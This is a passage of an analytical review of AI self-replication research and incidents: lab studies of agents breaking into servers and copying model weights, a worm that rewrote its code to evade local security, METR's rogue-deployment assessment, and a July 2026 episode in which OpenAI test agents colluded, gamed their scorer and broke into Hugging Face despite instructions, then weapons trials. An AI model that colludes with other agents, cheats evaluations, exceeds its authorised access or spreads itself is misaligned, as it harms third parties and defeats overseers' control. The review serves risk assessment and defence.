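| The number of attempts, all limits, and whether success was still rising at the limit | Whether it had simply run out of budget |
| The scaffold, the tools and the work spent adapting them to each model | Whether a difference between models is really a difference between scaffolds |
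| Any further training before the test | Whether modest extra work would have produced a pass |
| Login details, weights, scripts, hardware and targets supplied at the start | How much of the chain the agent completed |
| Human interventions and simulated responses | Which steps somebody else performed |
| The grading rule, and whether anyone read the passing runs | Whether the passes are genuine |
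| Success rates without each aid | How much of a pass belongs to the engineers |

According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others. METR disclosed this and treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds. A reader who didn't know about the uneven tuning might attribute the whole difference between two models' results to the models, when some of it may come from the tuning.

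Pan and colleagues disclosed more of the items on this list than OpenAI did. They published their scaffold, the full instruction, the time limits and the contents of the agent's folder, so critics could see how much help the agents had. They left out the ablations. OpenAI described its scaffold in a sentence or two and printed the full instructions for only one of o1's three main tasks, though it did read the passing runs. Its tasks were closer to what an AI would have to do to acquire compute, but outsiders can't tell whether o1 failed them because it lacked the ability or because of the set-up.

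## What laboratory demonstrations of self-replication performed and what they were given

The agents Fudan tested in 2024 and 2025 copied themselves onto machines for which they already had login details. In 2026 other researchers began to combine copying with breaking into the target machines. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published such an experiment in May, a team led from the University of Toronto followed in June, and Anthropic published a partial version in October. Researchers at Fudan tested break-ins without copying on a much larger set of servers. All four groups used test systems and did some of the work that an AI acting without help would have to do itself.

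### Breaking in, then copying

For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade ran more than 1,000 trials. In the basic version, one machine ran the agent and held a set of model weights, and another ran a web application with one security flaw. A single prompt set the whole task and gave the agent the target's name and web address. The agent had to find the flaw and choose a method itself.

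In a typical successful run, the agent looked over the web application, found the flaw and used it to reach the administrator's pages, where it found a username and password for the server. After logging in, it checked that the machine had a suitable GPU and enough disk space. It then copied the weights across, installed the software that runs them and sent the new copy a test question.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Copy answered |
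|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, so the rise from 6% to 81% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came from the newer models being better at moving a large model and getting it to run. OpenAI's models improved in a similar way. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 produced one in 12 of 36 runs (33%). The rates are uncertain because there were so few runs (the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 65% to 90%), but chance can't explain the improvement.

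Palisade left refusals out of these rates, which is reasonable in a test of capability but makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its score to 15%.

The 81% is also not strictly a rate of self-replication, because Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and the agents had no access to their own weights. They instead installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from Alibaba that Palisade had placed on the starting machine. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face rather than copying it, although nobody had suggested this. Qwen completed the same job in only 19% of its own runs, so a worm started by Opus 4.6 would become much less capable after the first machine. To copy itself, Opus would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic and then find hardware that could run them.

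The highest score for a model that copied itself is 33%, by Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-5.4 also scored 33%, but the equal scores don't show that the two models are equally able, because GPT-5.4 had to move a much larger model, about 119 gigabytes, and do the whole job in one session. The Qwen agents handed the second half of the job to a fresh sub-agent to avoid running out of room for their own notes.

Under that arrangement, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control of the target in 30 runs, but its sub-agent started in only 15 of them. Palisade attributes most later failures to transfers that timed out and to overfilled context windows (a context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once). A better scaffold might fix both problems, so these models can probably install themselves better than the Qwen scores suggest. However, they may well break into real servers less often than the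 scores suggest, because each target had one easily exploited flaw.

### Copies that made further copies

Palisade also tested whether a copy could do what the original had done. It saved the state of a captured machine, restarted from there and gave the copy a new target with a different flaw. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs against the second target, and the copies they made succeeded in 6% against the third.

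Each stage began from a working copy, so the chance of three successes in a row is only about one in a thousand. A real worm would not need three straight successes, because a copy that failed against one server could try another.

In a separate run, Palisade rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and prompted Qwen3.6-27B once, on the first machine. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human input, the model and its copies took over the other three machines in turn, each through a different kind of flaw. At a success rate of 33% per machine, all three takeovers would succeed about 4% of the time. The run is good evidence that such a chain can work, but it provides little evidence of how often it would. Palisade had also prepared the route by choosing machines with powerful GPUs, putting a vulnerable application on each target and setting up every machine so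 that the same network name led to the next one.

Scale is the usual objection to experiments like this. One cybersecurity expert told Live Science that copying a full language model is very different from spreading a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently couldn't replicate this way because it needs too many resources. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also look suspicious.

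Palisade had anticipated part of this. It points out that large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, that its agents used several different transfer methods, and that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies take a median of 10 days to notice an intruder. The comparison of times is weak, because the 10 days come from past intrusions, few of which would have involved copying something so large. The point about routine transfers is better, since the organisations that own suitable GPUs are often the ones that move models around. The objection about resources is right for Mythos but weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre GPU.

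Palisade's own list of limitations is more damaging than the expert's. Its targets had no firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection. They also left the server's login where an intruder could find it, which real web applications rarely do. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck in the wild would be finding GPU servers that current open models can reach and break into, a search its agents never had to do.

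### Break-ins against busier servers

A study with harder targets helps show how much the easy ones mattered. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models on 300 servers at Fudan. They took 30 publicly known flaws in real open-source software and ran each flawed program alongside one or three others with no known flaw. The agent received the server's address, a general-purpose scaffold and standard security tools, but no hint about which program to attack. It had three attempts at each server, each limited to about 40 minutes or 40 steps, and needed to succeed only once.

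Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with Claude Opus 4.5 just behind, and models from 2024 did worst. The number of sound programs on a server made little difference, with agents doing only about 7% better on average when there was one than when there were three.

Since the rates count the best of three attempts, Gemini's average success on a single attempt could be as low as about 32%.

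Both studies tested Opus 4.5. It took control of Palisade's target in every run that it didn't refuse, but got into somewhat under 70% of the Fudan servers with three tries at each. Palisade's targets were clearly easier. Installing a model was still the harder step for Opus 4.5, which produced a working copy in only 16% of the Palisade runs.

The tools included a library of ready-made attacks, so the agent mostly had to identify the program, pick the right attack and configure it. Gemini got into one server through a flaw that became public only after its training data ended, because the library already contained an attack for that flaw. Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of the failures to gaps in the tools and 42% to agents using the tools badly. The results are strong evidence that agents can use existing attacks, but weak evidence that they can invent new ones. An AI acting alone could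 also get such a library, since anyone can download one. Being told which server to attack, and that it was vulnerable, probably helped the agents more than the library did.

Luo and colleagues describe this as end-to-end penetration. It is only one component of acquiring compute, because the run ended once the agent could give the server commands. Nothing moved onto the server, and no defender responded. They acknowledge that decoy systems and active defences would affect the success rate on real networks.

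### A worm that chose its own targets

In the Toronto experiment, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent in a network and let it decide where to go. Their paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describes a worm that uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it reaches. Older computer worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws stops them.

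They released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and let each run continue for seven days without human involvement. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62% of the network, or about 88% of the machines it had accessed). The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

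The worm installed the language model only on captured machines that had a GPU. On other machines it installed just the agent software, which sent its queries to a model on a captured GPU machine. This let the worm spread to devices far too weak to run a model, but those copies depended on the machines with GPUs. At the start, the worm used GPU machines outside the network, which Guan and colleagues treated as captured at an earlier stage of the infection.

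This worm came with much more engineering than Palisade's agents. Its scaffold divided the attack into eight phases and checked that the agent had completed each one before letting it start the next. The scaffold also made the agent drop approaches that kept failing and gave it advice suited to the machine it was attacking. Ready-made tools handled connections and file transfers. Copies of the worm shared stolen passwords through a common store and reserved their targets so that no two copies attacked the same machine.

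Guan and colleagues gave it all this help because they had noticed that models small enough for one GPU forget passwords they have found, repeat attacks that have already failed and write faulty code. They argue that such models make good enough decisions but lack knowledge, which a scaffold can supply. Their results support this claim for a skilled attacker building from a small model. They are weaker evidence about an AI acting alone, which would have to write the scaffold itself or need someone to write it. According to *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* (U of T Engineering News), building such a worm still takes technical expertise. But an attacker only has to build it once, because the worm carries its scaffold with it.

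On several occasions the worm rewrote its own code to get around local security controls, although nobody had told it to improve itself. For this reason Guan and colleagues put every barrier that contained the worm outside the machines it could reach. The worm also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. It did not look for unknown flaws.

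The network was unusually easy to infect. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, whereas a real company would also have machines without one. The network ran no active defence software. Guan and colleagues write that surviving copies of the worm could reinfect cleaned machines, but no one in the experiment tried to clean any. The researchers also deliberately left out features that would make the worm harder to detect or remove.

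David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly. To avoid helping criminals, the team withheld the model's name and many details of the scaffold. This was sensible, but outsiders can't easily test how much of the worm's success came from the model rather than its engineers. The university is setting up a way for vetted researchers to request access.

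### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's and Toronto's agents both needed a powerful GPU somewhere. Zhou and Freeman (2026), at Anthropic, asked whether a worm could work without one in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. News coverage often conflated their experiments, which made it sound as if an AI had spread itself across computers in people's homes.

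One experiment tested only hardware. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes. The researchers set up the boxes by hand, so no AI had spread to them. Michael Bailey was referring to this arrangement when he objected that a model in pieces is "not full propagation."

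Another experiment tested installation on unfamiliar machines. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, got a similarly small model running on eight of nine types of hardware. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones when earlier agents passed on notes about what had and hadn't worked. For a worm, this improvement could matter more than the starting rate, since every copy would begin with notes from earlier copies.

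The complete chain ran on eight cloud machines in an isolated network, not on the television boxes or the nine types of hardware. A larger open model, GLM-5.2, had to find the machines, transfer a model to each, get it running and continue from there. It reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the other. With only five runs, the true rate of reaching all eight could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

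As in the Palisade runs with Claude, the model that did the work installed a different model on the machines. According to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 installed one with 8 billion parameters. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open model tested that completed the whole evaluation. Models small enough for cheap devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected these smaller models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

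Press accounts disagree about the break-in. *Anthropic предупреждает* says that the researchers left it out on purpose because earlier work had shown that small models can exploit flaws. The Geek's *ИИ-черви становятся реальностью* says that they made it easier, and *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that they removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman call the evaluations "simplified". By any of these accounts, GLM-5.2 never had to get past realistic security, so its four successes in five are evidence about finding, installing and spreading, but little evidence about hacking.

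Leaving out the break-in matters more because other studies haven't tested it under the same conditions. Luo and colleagues tested break-ins against servers running web and database software, using agents powered by models on separate hardware. Nobody has shown that a worm on television boxes could plan its attacks with the small model it would have to use, which would run at a fraction of a token per second.

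Such a worm would also spread slowly. The Geek reports Anthropic's estimate that a single new infection could take more than a day. The worm could still grow if devices stayed infected long enough. When internet providers isolated networks infected with Mirai, an earlier worm that attacked connected devices, they cleaned up 92% within 14 days, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*. If owners removed infections at a constant rate, that pace would give each one an average life of about five and a half days, and a worm would grow only if each copy took less time than that, on average, to infect another device. None of the four studies measured how long a copy survives once people start removing it.

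### The steps side by side

The table shows who did each step. "Not tested" means that the step formed no part of the experiment.

| Step | Palisade | Luo and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn money and rent machines | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Find a target | Researchers named it | Researchers gave its address | AI, among 33 vulnerable machines | AI, among eight prepared machines |
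| Break in | AI, through one easy flaw | AI, with ready-made attacks on known flaws | AI, with expert guidance on known flaws | Researchers removed or simplified it |
| Obtain a model's weights | Researchers supplied them | Not tested | Researchers supplied them | Researchers supplied them |
| Install and start the model | AI | Not tested | AI, with ready-made tools, where there was a GPU | AI |
| Copy the same model that did the work | Qwen models only | Not tested | Yes, where there was a GPU | No, a smaller model |
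| Continue to further machines | Yes, three targets in a row | Not tested | Yes, up to seven generations | Yes, up to eight machines |
| Survive an owner's attempts at removal | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

No study in the table tested whether an agent with an ordinary scaffold could find its own targets, break into them and install itself. The Toronto worm did all three with a scaffold built for the purpose, and Palisade's Qwen agents did the last two with an ordinary one. The studies also didn't test replication against a defender who fights back, or combine it with theft of a closed model's weights.

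Researchers could fill some of these gaps in the laboratory by putting Palisade's agents into a network like Toronto's, adding machines without known flaws, and letting a security team remove the copies it finds. They could then measure how many new machines each copy takes over before the team removes it.

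## What agents have done on real systems, and what assessors had forecast

Even that experiment would only measure what agents can do when researchers tell them to spread. Whether agents do anything similar elsewhere depends on whether they try and what they can reach from where they run. Some assessors therefore hold a third view. They accept component tests and laboratory chains as evidence of ability, but want to combine them with facts about the company where the agents work, such as how the agents behave on hard tasks, which machines they can reach and who is watching them.

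### Means, motive and opportunity

METR applied this view in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026. It sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). It then judged whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, and how well that deployment would withstand security and monitoring.

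Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast the models were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR also drew on its own tests, safety reports that were already published, and a recent exercise in which testers looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

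METR assessed companies rather than single models, and it plans to repeat the assessment without waiting for product releases. A test tied to releases would have missed the model that did most of the damage in July, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to rise substantially within months.

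The process had weaknesses, most of which METR disclosed. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR noted a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant. No company could veto the public report, though.

"Plausibly" is also hard to score because METR attached no probability to it. A year without any rogue deployment would have been consistent with the finding. But one deployment that survived a determined clean-up would have refuted the claim about robustness.

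### The attack of July 2026

Less than four months later, OpenAI's testing provided a partial check. The company had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden text. Many of the tasks were impossible by accident, and OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

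OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without open internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR attributes roughly 95% of the agents involved to the research prototype, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. Workers are separate software environments that can share a machine, so the agents may have reached fewer than 41 physical computers. They took full control of at least one production server and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also started their own workloads in two connected clusters, which are groups of machines that engineers manage together. They gained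 this wider control less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker.

On July 19, agents in a separate test run gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own clusters. They ran on a different internal model and relied partly on material the earlier agents had left behind. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published an account of this second intrusion. The independent investigation of the earlier July attack stopped at July 13.

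### What the agents wanted the machines for

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. There was far too much for three people, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, and METR warns that those agents made errors. One analysis sorted 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour by their reasons for joining, and an agent could have more than one reason.

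| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that scored their tasks, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

Hugging Face similarly describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation, in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI emphasizes the search for answers more, and METR the search for ways to fool the scorer, but in both accounts the agents were trying to get a better test result.

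The agents didn't need the attack, because within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to produce the correct hidden text for any task. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so they kept looking for a way around that check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials matter most for the question of acquiring compute. Their original instructions didn't ask them to do this, though the agents urged and assigned one another to join in. One had asked the others to look for Hugging Face logins, and 25 of the 100 joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. They sought the infrastructure and logins as a step towards something else. There is much less evidence that they sought to keep themselves running. Dozens of agents worked on experiments that were likely to end or spoil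 their own runs, because the results would help the others. An AI that valued its own survival would be unlikely to do this, though these agents were in one kind of test and others may behave differently.

Each agent in the July attack had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and the agents understood that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and a third carried on but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. These were exceptions. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026) makes the common argument that if developers don't specify limits, they shouldn't be surprised when a program tries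 every option. That argument fits the July attack poorly, since the agents had been given limits.

Companies have more direct control over the opportunities agents get and the conditions they work under. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. When it ran the model with the instructions and software of its public coding product, instead of the bare set-up it uses for research models, the rate of such attacks fell to less than 1% of what it had been. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI by then knew what to look for. They are still good evidence for METR's approach, because the model's hacking skill was much the same in both settings and a capability score would not have shown the difference.

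### The attack measured against the five steps

The table compares the July events, including the July 19 intrusion, with the steps an AI would need to acquire and keep computing power.

| Step | What the public accounts report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Getting money or credentials | Agents found working logins of Hugging Face users on the internet, then took more from inside the company. No account mentions earnings or purchases | Done, by theft |
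| Getting machines | Agents ran code on 41 workers, controlled at least one server fully and later administered an OpenAI cluster | Done |
| Installing a working model | No account mentions a copy of any model on the seized machines | Not observed |
| Keeping it running | The agents ran on OpenAI's hardware and OpenAI's budget throughout | Done by OpenAI, not by the agents |
| Surviving attempts to remove it | Both companies cut the agents off, and no account mentions a foothold that outlasted the final clean-up | Not achieved |

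The agents got past the first step by using valid logins that people had left where anyone could find them, a route that component tests could easily have missed. They also tried to open accounts in the ordinary way. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction from public evidence, reports that they tried to build software to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI told METR that it had seen no account successfully created. That weakness hardly mattered once the agents had another route, as was also the case with the identity check that every model failed in RepliBench.

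The accounts don't describe any purchase of compute either. The closest event was on July 19, when agents used OpenAI's credentials to create networking equipment in its cloud account. This added resources at OpenAI's expense, but not computers that could run a model.

The attack differs most from the laboratory worms in the third step. The seized machines carried out commands, while the models that chose the commands stayed on OpenAI's hardware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) referred to a "self-migrating" system for controlling the attack, but this was the channel for passing commands, not an AI moving between computers. Swarm traces also reports that the agents turned Hugging Face's workers into reusable infrastructure and interacted with language models hosted there, but using those models is different from installing a copy of their own.

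At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. The captured machines could not continue the work on their own. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. One of them assumed the error message meant a temporary fault and decided to wait until the service recovered.

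An earlier episode looks more like survival, though the agents kept nothing from before the clean-up. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The staff rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' access. Tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents were on the internet again. These were new agents that OpenAI had launched. OpenAI says that some of them ran on a model it had trained while the earlier misbehaviour was going on, and its reviews suggest that training had rewarded similar conduct. A learned habit probably survived the clean-up, because rebuilding a server can't remove it.

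The final clean-up was more thorough. On July 20, OpenAI's staff shut down six workloads and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 25 they had stopped all training and use of the research prototype. OpenAI had reported on July 23 that everything running on that family of models had been shut down, but it then found another version still in use, which it stopped on July 29. Nobody had hidden that version, and the company might take longer to find a model that was trying to stay hidden.

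The two missing steps are weak evidence of what the agents could have done, because nobody had told them to copy themselves and a copy on a stolen server would not have raised their scores. In laboratory tests, agents had already installed open models on machines they had broken into. A closed model would first have to obtain its own weights, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention any weights being stolen. An independent investigation might settle whether the July 19 agents could have reached their own weights.

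### Four kinds of rogue activity

In October, Sourbut separated four things people were calling "rogue AI": breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to a system, and breaking out means leaving the environment meant to contain the AI. He treats both as established facts, with the attack on Hugging Face as his main example. He calls the other two hypothetical.

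These categories match the steps fairly well. The July agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which gave them control of machines. Full escape would require the remaining steps, from getting a working installation to surviving attempts to remove it.

The July 19 intrusion is harder to classify. The agents had administrator control of their own developer's cluster, which looks close to insider infiltration, but OpenAI had started them for a test, an alarm went off the same day, and staff began stopping them within hours. METR defines a rogue deployment as one that runs without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible, and it's unclear whether the definition covers this case. OpenAI knew the agents were running and had permitted that, but it didn't know what they were doing and hadn't authorised that work.

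### Other cases on real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic blamed a configuration error at an outside evaluator. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Claude hacked four companies, and that Google's Gemini hacked three in cybersecurity experiments.

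AISI disclosed in August that AI models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. The models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

That is about 8% of runs at AISI, compared with one run in 47,000 at Anthropic. Both sets of runs included Claude, so the gap can't be read as a difference between models. Anthropic's total covers many tests, and in most of them the agent may have had no path to a real company and no reason to look for one. A rate of misbehaviour therefore means little without a description of the setting. No public account of these cases describes an agent installing a copy of itself or keeping access to a machine after being discovered.

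ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission, comes closer to the step of acquiring money. It used chips that it already had access to but that its developers had assigned to other work. Mining turns computing power into money, which could in principle buy more computing power, but ROME is not known to have bought any.

Criminals have completed more of the chain, but with people doing part of it. Thieves who take over cloud accounts can run agents on compute stolen from the victims' AI quotas. A person steals the access, starts the agent, and can restart it elsewhere if the account's owner shuts it down. These cases show that stolen compute can support an agent for a while, but not that an agent could get and replace that compute on its own.

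Victims may be unable to tell the two kinds of attack apart. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it knew that an AI system had carried it out but not which model. It supposed that an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model. Only a comparison of stolen credentials and other traces linked the intrusion to OpenAI. Some attacks that investigators now attribute to criminals could have begun the same way.

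Self-funding agents raise the opposite problem, since their owners want them to be independent. On Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, agents issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay for their servers, and the successful ones can launch offspring with altered traits. This is the closest example of the full cycle of earning, renting and copying. But people wrote the rules, launched the first agents and buy the tokens, and nobody is trying to take the servers away. Paying for servers under those conditions shows that an agent can attract buyers, which is only one part of supporting itself against opposition.

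The lack of a known attempt by an AI to hold computers also deserves less weight now than it did in the spring, because these cases suggest that even a large or clumsy attempt might go unnoticed for months. In May and June, OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki, which they used to share answers, but this became public only in September, when independent researchers published the evidence. Another outsider found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent odd files to the company's servers from May 13. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents scoped out Hugging Face* reports that experts who reviewed the activity thought it looked like reconnaissance, though they found no sign that it led to a break-in at the time. An AI that ran up large bills would probably attract attention sooner than one that edited a neglected website.

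### Whether earlier results had predicted it

Several assessments from before July can be set beside what happened.

| Assessment | What it led readers to expect | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | Models are best at getting money and compute, and worst at installing copies and keeping access | Agents seized machines, with no reported copy and no lasting foothold |
| AISI, December 2025 | Models are unlikely to complete several steps in a row undetected in real conditions | Newer models completed many steps before either company stopped them |
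| METR, February to March 2026 | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments | About 1,200 agents did unauthorised work inside authorised runs |
| METR, February to March 2026 | Agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust | The agents lost their access once staff acted against them |
| METR, same report | Agents often break rules and deceive on hard tasks | 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were ones no model had ever solved |

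Component tests had shown that agents were better at getting into machines than at staying on them, and the same pattern appeared in July, when agents got in and didn't stay. This is limited support for the tests, because the agents had no reason to install copies and may never have tried. The last row shows a clearer match between forecast and outcome. METR had found that agents tended to break rules when tasks were difficult, and the agents with impossible tasks were the ones that looked for ways to cheat.

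METR's two findings on rogue deployments also held up, if the July events count as a rogue deployment, although METR's word "small" probably doesn't fit 1,200 agents. But METR had assessed the models of February and March, and had said the danger would grow.

Sourbut writes that people in his field had foreseen all this and had been warning about it for years. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the intrusion matched an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting, but at the time it still assumed that somebody had aimed the AI at it. That forecast seems to have been about people using AI to attack, whereas the intrusion happened because a company's own test went wrong.

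In the online argument that followed, one commentator offered more specific precedents. In April, an Anthropic model had escaped a sandbox after its testers told it to. A month before the attack, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in tests more often than any other model it had measured. The commentator argued that, given both results, a cheating agent would eventually break out without being told to. Others replied that this was easy to say afterwards. The commentator conceded that he had not predicted it, and the participants could name only one person who had published a similar prediction before the attack. They challenged each other to write down what would happen next.

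Both sides are partly right. Earlier results supported a prediction that capable agents would eventually cheat by breaking into something, but a single agent stealing an answer from a neighbouring folder would also have fitted that prediction. The July incident was serious because hundreds of agents found each other and worked together for days against another company, and hardly anyone had described that possibility beforehand.

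Ordinary tests could not easily have revealed this, because it depended on how many agents were running. Suppose that each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting such a collaboration, and that the agents act independently until one does. By the same arithmetic as pass@k, the chance that a collaboration starts is about 1% in a test with 100 agents and about 95% in a run with 30,000. Once it had started, the agents no longer acted independently, since nearly every agent that had joined the group by then also joined the attack. A developer can therefore find no problem in a careful test and still have an incident in the next large run of the same model.

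Earlier incidents at OpenAI were the best available predictors, better than test scores. In May, its agents reached the internet without permission and used other people's Hugging Face logins. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later, they found that agents had administrator control of an internal service, and the tests continued after two days of repairs. The leaders responsible for security hadn't understood that the agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

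OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack, so the claim doesn't test whether it would catch an unfamiliar one. METR's next assessment, tentatively planned for late 2026, could provide a fairer test. It would help if METR attached probabilities to its findings and said in advance what would count as a small rogue deployment, since the events of July showed how open to interpretation the current wording is.

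## What the evidence on weapons control shows

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July took machines that nobody had given them. Nearly all the evidence about AI and weapons comes from trials in which people gave a system control and observed how well it performed. Such trials can show that an AI is able to fly, aim or plan an attack, but they are little help in judging whether it could take a weapon from an army that wanted to keep it. Public evidence is fairly strong on operating weapons, weaker on how models decide to use them, and almost absent on how an AI would get hold of them.

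### Operating weapons

In December 2022 AI software began flying the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, over Edwards Air Force Base in California. DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights by September 2023, including "nose-to-nose" dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes these as the first such fights in the air. It continued the flights in 2024. The AI chose the manoeuvres. Safety pilots on board could disengage it but never had to during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

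Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials called the results impressive but withheld the AI's record of wins and losses on national-security grounds. So outsiders know that the AI could fly mock combat without the crew stepping in, but not whether it fought better than a person. The AI was specialised flying software rather than a language model, so its flying skill is no evidence that it could plan a break-in.

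Later trials came closer to actual strikes. In February 2025, software from the company Shield AI flew an MQ-20 Avenger drone between set points while avoiding restricted zones. In a second test, the Avenger flew a combat patrol in formation with a simulated copy of itself, according to Defence Blog's *AI takes control of Avenger drone in live tests*. In July 2026, the US Air Force and the company Anduril tested the YFQ-44A, a drone that located and targeted a "digital threat" and launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. A human supervised the launch, according to OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026).

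In February, the start-up Scout AI (2026) published a video of the most relevant trial for language models, filmed in California. A commander gave the company's system, Fury, an objective in ordinary language. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models about a tenth of that size on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, which flew towards an unarmed truck. One drone then received what TechSpot calls "computational clearance" to detonate an explosive charge, which suggests that software gave the final go-ahead.

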